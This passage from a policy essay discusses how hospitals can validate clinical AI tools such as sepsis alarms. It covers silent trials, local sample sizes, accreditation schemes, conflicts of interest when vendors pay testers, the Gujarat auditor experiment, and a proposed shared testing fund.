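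Testing one version of a tool at several hospitals shows how much its performance varies between them, as the four-system study of Epic's second sepsis alarm did. Such studies are rare. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of published research, found external or multicentre validation in only 15 of the records it examined in detail (5.5%). In a comparison across sites described in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, only three of seven models for childhood pneumonia reached an acceptable standard.

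In a silent trial, the product runs on a hospital's live data, but clinicians don't see its output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists faults that a silent trial can reveal and a test on old records can't, such as inputs that arrive unreliably, slow responses and more alerts than staff can handle.

Performance often drops at this stage. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent trial of a system that looks for a group of drug side effects in clinical notes. The system did worse on 884 new notes than on older ones, which the researchers attributed to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. Its grade for the side effects matched the human reviewers' grade in 62% of the notes.

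Hospitals have no formal guidance for designing silent trials, and terms and reporting vary widely, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidance, would like silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI (Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*). Even a perfect silent trial cannot show whether the alarm helps patients, because no nurse or doctor acts on its alerts.

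Monitoring figures are harder to interpret when clinicians act on the alarm. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without an alarm, and the alarm flags 60 of them early. Prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 60. The hospital's records then contain 80 cases, of which the alarm flagged 40, so the alarm's measured sensitivity is 50% instead of 60%. The 20 patients who avoided sepsis count as false alerts. A hospital can avoid this problem by switching the alarm on in some wards before others and comparing patient outcomes.

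Hospitals can also pool reports of problems with AI, which can alert one hospital to a fault that another has found. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its error-reporting network to such reports (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The reports don't give an error rate, because staff report only the errors they notice and nobody counts the correct outputs.

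### How many patients a local test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know its alarm's sensitivity to within five percentage points, and the true figure is about 60%. For 95% confidence, the usual formula gives the number of true cases it needs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370

Here p is the sensitivity and m is the margin of error. Only patients who have the disease count towards n. If 3.3% of encounters involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 11,000 encounters to find 370 cases. The last column applies this to a small hospital with 1,500 encounters a year, about 50 of them with sepsis.

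| Margin of error | Sepsis cases needed | Encounters needed | Time at the small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 370 | 11,200 | 7.5 years |
| ±10 points | 92 | 2,800 | 1.9 years |
| ±15 points | 41 | 1,240 | 10 months |

After seven and a half years, the vendor would probably have replaced the alarm. Somebody also has to check the patients the alarm never flagged to find the cases it missed. At ten minutes per record, reading 11,000 records takes more than 1,800 hours. Software that applies a fixed definition of sepsis can do most of this work, but a hospital needs an analyst to set it up.

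Real silent trials are often much smaller than 11,000 encounters. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at GOSH, a children's hospital in London, that covered 1,052 admissions. The model predicted length of stay, which every admission has, so every admission added to the evidence. A silent trial of a sepsis alarm with the same number of admissions, and sepsis again in 3.3% of them, would include only about 35 cases, and its margin of error would be 16 points either way.

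Small tests are still worth running, because they can expose a large exaggeration. If a vendor claims that an alarm catches 80% of cases and it actually catches 50%, it will catch about 10 of the first 20. An alarm that caught 80% would do that badly in only about one in 400 such tests. The small hospital would see 20 cases in five months. It can also learn fairly soon how many alerts are false, since it needs to check only the patients the alarm flagged.

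Small hospitals need to pool their data to get a precise figure. Ten hospitals of this size would collect 370 cases in about nine months. But this gives an average, and the performance of Epic's models varied widely between hospitals. A hospital can combine the average with the result of its own small test. Suppose the pooled sensitivity is 60%, with a standard deviation of eight points between hospitals, and the small hospital's alarm catches 23 of its own 50 cases, or 46%, with a margin of error of 14 points. If the hospital weights the two figures by their precision, its best estimate is about 52%, with a margin of error of about ten points.

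### Which hospitals test, and which rely on others

Many American hospitals already belong to groups that can share the work of testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the survey answers on local testing by type of hospital. The table covers hospitals with predictive AI in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Monitored most or all after launch |
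|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 65% |

Belonging to a system made a bigger difference to testing than size did. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small member could answer yes after one central test. Pooling should work this way, but some of the 76% may never have looked at results for their own patients. Among independent hospitals, the share that tested most or all models for accuracy did not grow, going from 44% in 2023 to 41% in 2024.

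Hospitals that used the market-leading records software were much more likely to test for accuracy than those with other software (80% compared with 52%). The vendor's testing tools may have helped, but its customers may also be larger and richer.

*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) points out that nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that small community hospitals are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. It asks whether thousands of organisations should each repeat the same work. Hospitals can rely on state licences instead of examining every doctor from scratch, but no agency provides an equivalent for AI.

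### The assurance laboratories that never opened

The most ambitious plan to fill this gap came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and start-ups. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" that would test products before hospitals bought them. Brian Anderson, who runs CHAI, spoke of about 30 labs, and in October 2024 he told reporters that two would be running by the end of the year. That same month, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the customers would be, who would pay and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest.

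CHAI gave up the plan in early 2025 and announced the change in June. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had expected clinicians to care most about testing before purchase, but they wanted help with monitoring. He recalled a well-funded hospital that spent millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. CHAI now recommends companies whose software helps hospitals oversee their own AI. This may be useful, but a hospital without an analyst gets less from it than from a finished test report. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* credits CHAI with two assurance laboratories, but according to Fierce Healthcare, the BeeKeeper arrangement was the closest CHAI came to having one.

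The plan also had political opponents. Reader (2024) reported that start-ups and investors, who had been left out of the planning, were worried about it. Four Republican members of Congress wrote that such laboratories would "lead to regulatory capture and stifle innovation", according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI. The article appeared months after CHAI had dropped the laboratories, so it can't have caused the failure, though earlier opposition may have contributed. Nobody had settled who would pay for the laboratories, which would have been a problem under any government.

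### What hospitals and vendors can get certified

CHAI's partnership with the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, has lasted longer. In September 2025 they issued guidance telling hospitals to obtain validation data from vendors, test products on local patients and monitor them after launch, more often when a tool is closer to patient care. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, hospitals should also discuss who will do the monitoring when they negotiate the purchase.

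Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing their accreditation. If the Joint Commission made following it a condition of accreditation, most would have to comply, because hospitals need accreditation to bill public and private insurers, as Palmieri and colleagues note. A court might already treat the guidance as a sign of what reasonable care involves. That could put pressure on small hospitals that can't afford to follow it, although courts may take a hospital's resources into account.

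In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for organisations that use AI responsibly. It covers areas including governance, data management and monitoring, but "does not validate or certify individual products or tools" (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn it in late July (Hackensack Meridian Health, *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). URAC, another accreditation body, gave its first health care AI accreditations to three companies in August (Pennic, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, 2026). A hospital with good procedures is more likely to notice a bad alarm, but its certificate is not evidence that the alarm works.

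The American Heart Association and the data company Dandelion Health run a laboratory that tests models for predicting heart disease and related conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* reports that Dandelion can also assemble patient records that resemble those of a particular hospital. Testing on these records is a helpful substitute for local testing at a hospital with 50 cases a year, but it can't reveal faults in the hospital's own data.

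In July 2026, the vendor Ultromics announced that its software could identify patients with a common form of heart failure "up to nine months earlier" than standard care, in a test on Dandelion's data (DAIC's *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (2026)). "Up to" describes the best case, and a buyer would want to know the typical gain and the number of false alerts. Even if the software could have flagged a patient in stored records, the alert might not have changed what the doctor did. The American Heart Association's page for the laboratory, now called AI TORCH, describes the service and links to webinars but doesn't list products with their scores, so a buyer can't see whether other products did badly.

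### When the vendor pays the tester

Developers pay for the Heart Association's reviews. The association has a century-old reputation to protect, but a laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to keep vendors happy. Vendors also have a reason to pick a lenient laboratory if they can choose. If the FTC's allegations were right, Evolv was closely involved in a field test that it then advertised as independent.

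The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which they choose and pay. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose over a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

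Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
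3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

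Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. Plants slightly over the limit had less to fear, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

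### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

AI testing has the same conflict of interest, but back-checks, one part of the remedy, would be easier. Pollution changes from day to day, so a back-check ten days later may differ from the original audit even if that audit was honest. With AI, a second laboratory can run the same version of an alarm on the same stored records, and any difference must come from how one of the laboratories did the test.

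Gujarat's use of standard measurements would be harder to copy. The auditors and back-checkers there measured the same pollutants by the same procedures, but a sepsis alarm's AUROC depends on which accepted definition of sepsis the tester uses. A laboratory could choose the definition that gives the vendor a better score without reporting anything false. Whoever runs the scheme would have to choose the definition, the patients and the method of counting before the test.

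Random assignment also requires several testers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while a vendor of heart software may find only one or two suitable laboratories. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and plants could be closed for not submitting one. Even so, about 30% of the plants submitted none in a typical year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. American vendors can avoid a laboratory they expect to be strict. The scheme would work only if large hospital groups or insurers refused to pay for untested products. That would also give vendors the kind of reason to improve that the dirtiest plants had.

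Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Their data suggest that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own, but they argue that higher pay without back-checks would probably have achieved little. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund therefore might not produce the same result. The trial lasted two years, and back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

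### A common fund

Hospitals could pay for tests instead of vendors, which would remove the vendor's financial influence over the tester. But when one hospital pays for a good test, every other hospital can use the results for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Public funding would solve that problem, but the US health department has ruled it out for now.

The most practical arrangement is probably a fund that vendors pay into in proportion to their sales. The fund would choose the laboratory, pay it a fixed fee and order back-checks. If a thorough test costs $150,000 and 500 hospitals use the product, the test costs $300 per hospital, which the vendor will probably add to its price. If each hospital instead ran its own $40,000 study, together they would spend $20 million. Hospitals would still need short silent trials to catch faults in their own data, but these could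 be much smaller because the shared test would already have measured the alarm's average performance.

A levy on sales would also be easier on small companies. A vendor with $1 million in sales would pay $5,000 at a rate of 0.5%, far less than the price of the test. Larger vendors would cover the difference, and they might reasonably object to paying for their competitors' tests.

### Delay, capture, trade secrets and updates

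Testing delays good products as well as bad ones. If an alarm would prevent one death a month, delaying its use for a six-month silent trial leads to six deaths it would have prevented. The delay is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the alarm prevents any deaths, and hospitals can shorten it by running the trial while they train staff. Silent testing can also speed up approval. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how Britain's National Health Service first ran an X-ray tool with its output hidden from radiologists. Because the trial changed nothing for patients, local managers could approve it as a routine service evaluation, and its results then helped to set up the tool.

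The fear that large vendors will capture the laboratories has some basis. Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI, were members of CHAI. A dominant company could press for a test that suits its own product, for example one that requires data in a format only its software produces. But hospitals without test results often choose well-known vendors, which favours large companies too. A small vendor with an excellent alarm has more to gain from a fair test than Epic does. Capture would be harder if there were several laboratories, hospitals rather than vendors controlled the test rules, and every result was published.

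Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to oppose testing than to oppose disclosure, because a laboratory can measure an alarm's errors without seeing its code. Vendors had more reason to worry about CHAI's idea of putting laboratories in academic medical centres, because some of these centres develop AI themselves. A secure environment like BeeKeeper's reduces the risk of exposing trade secrets, as long as the vendor trusts the company that runs it.

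Updates are the hardest problem, because a result applies only to the version tested. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after changes to the model, prompts, interfaces or sources of knowledge, and a vendor may change one of these every month. Repeating the full validation each time would be impractical, but a laboratory that has kept its test records can run a new version on them within days. The laboratory would have to replace some of the records regularly, or vendors would learn from repeated attempts what scores well. Hospitals can also run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and review the patients on whom the two disagree.

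Performance can also change while the software stays the same, because patients and working habits change. *Validation is not enough* offers a simple way to track this, which is to compare a system's results before launch with those from the first six months of use and with later results. A small hospital has so few cases that it would need to pool its figures with other hospitals' even for this comparison.
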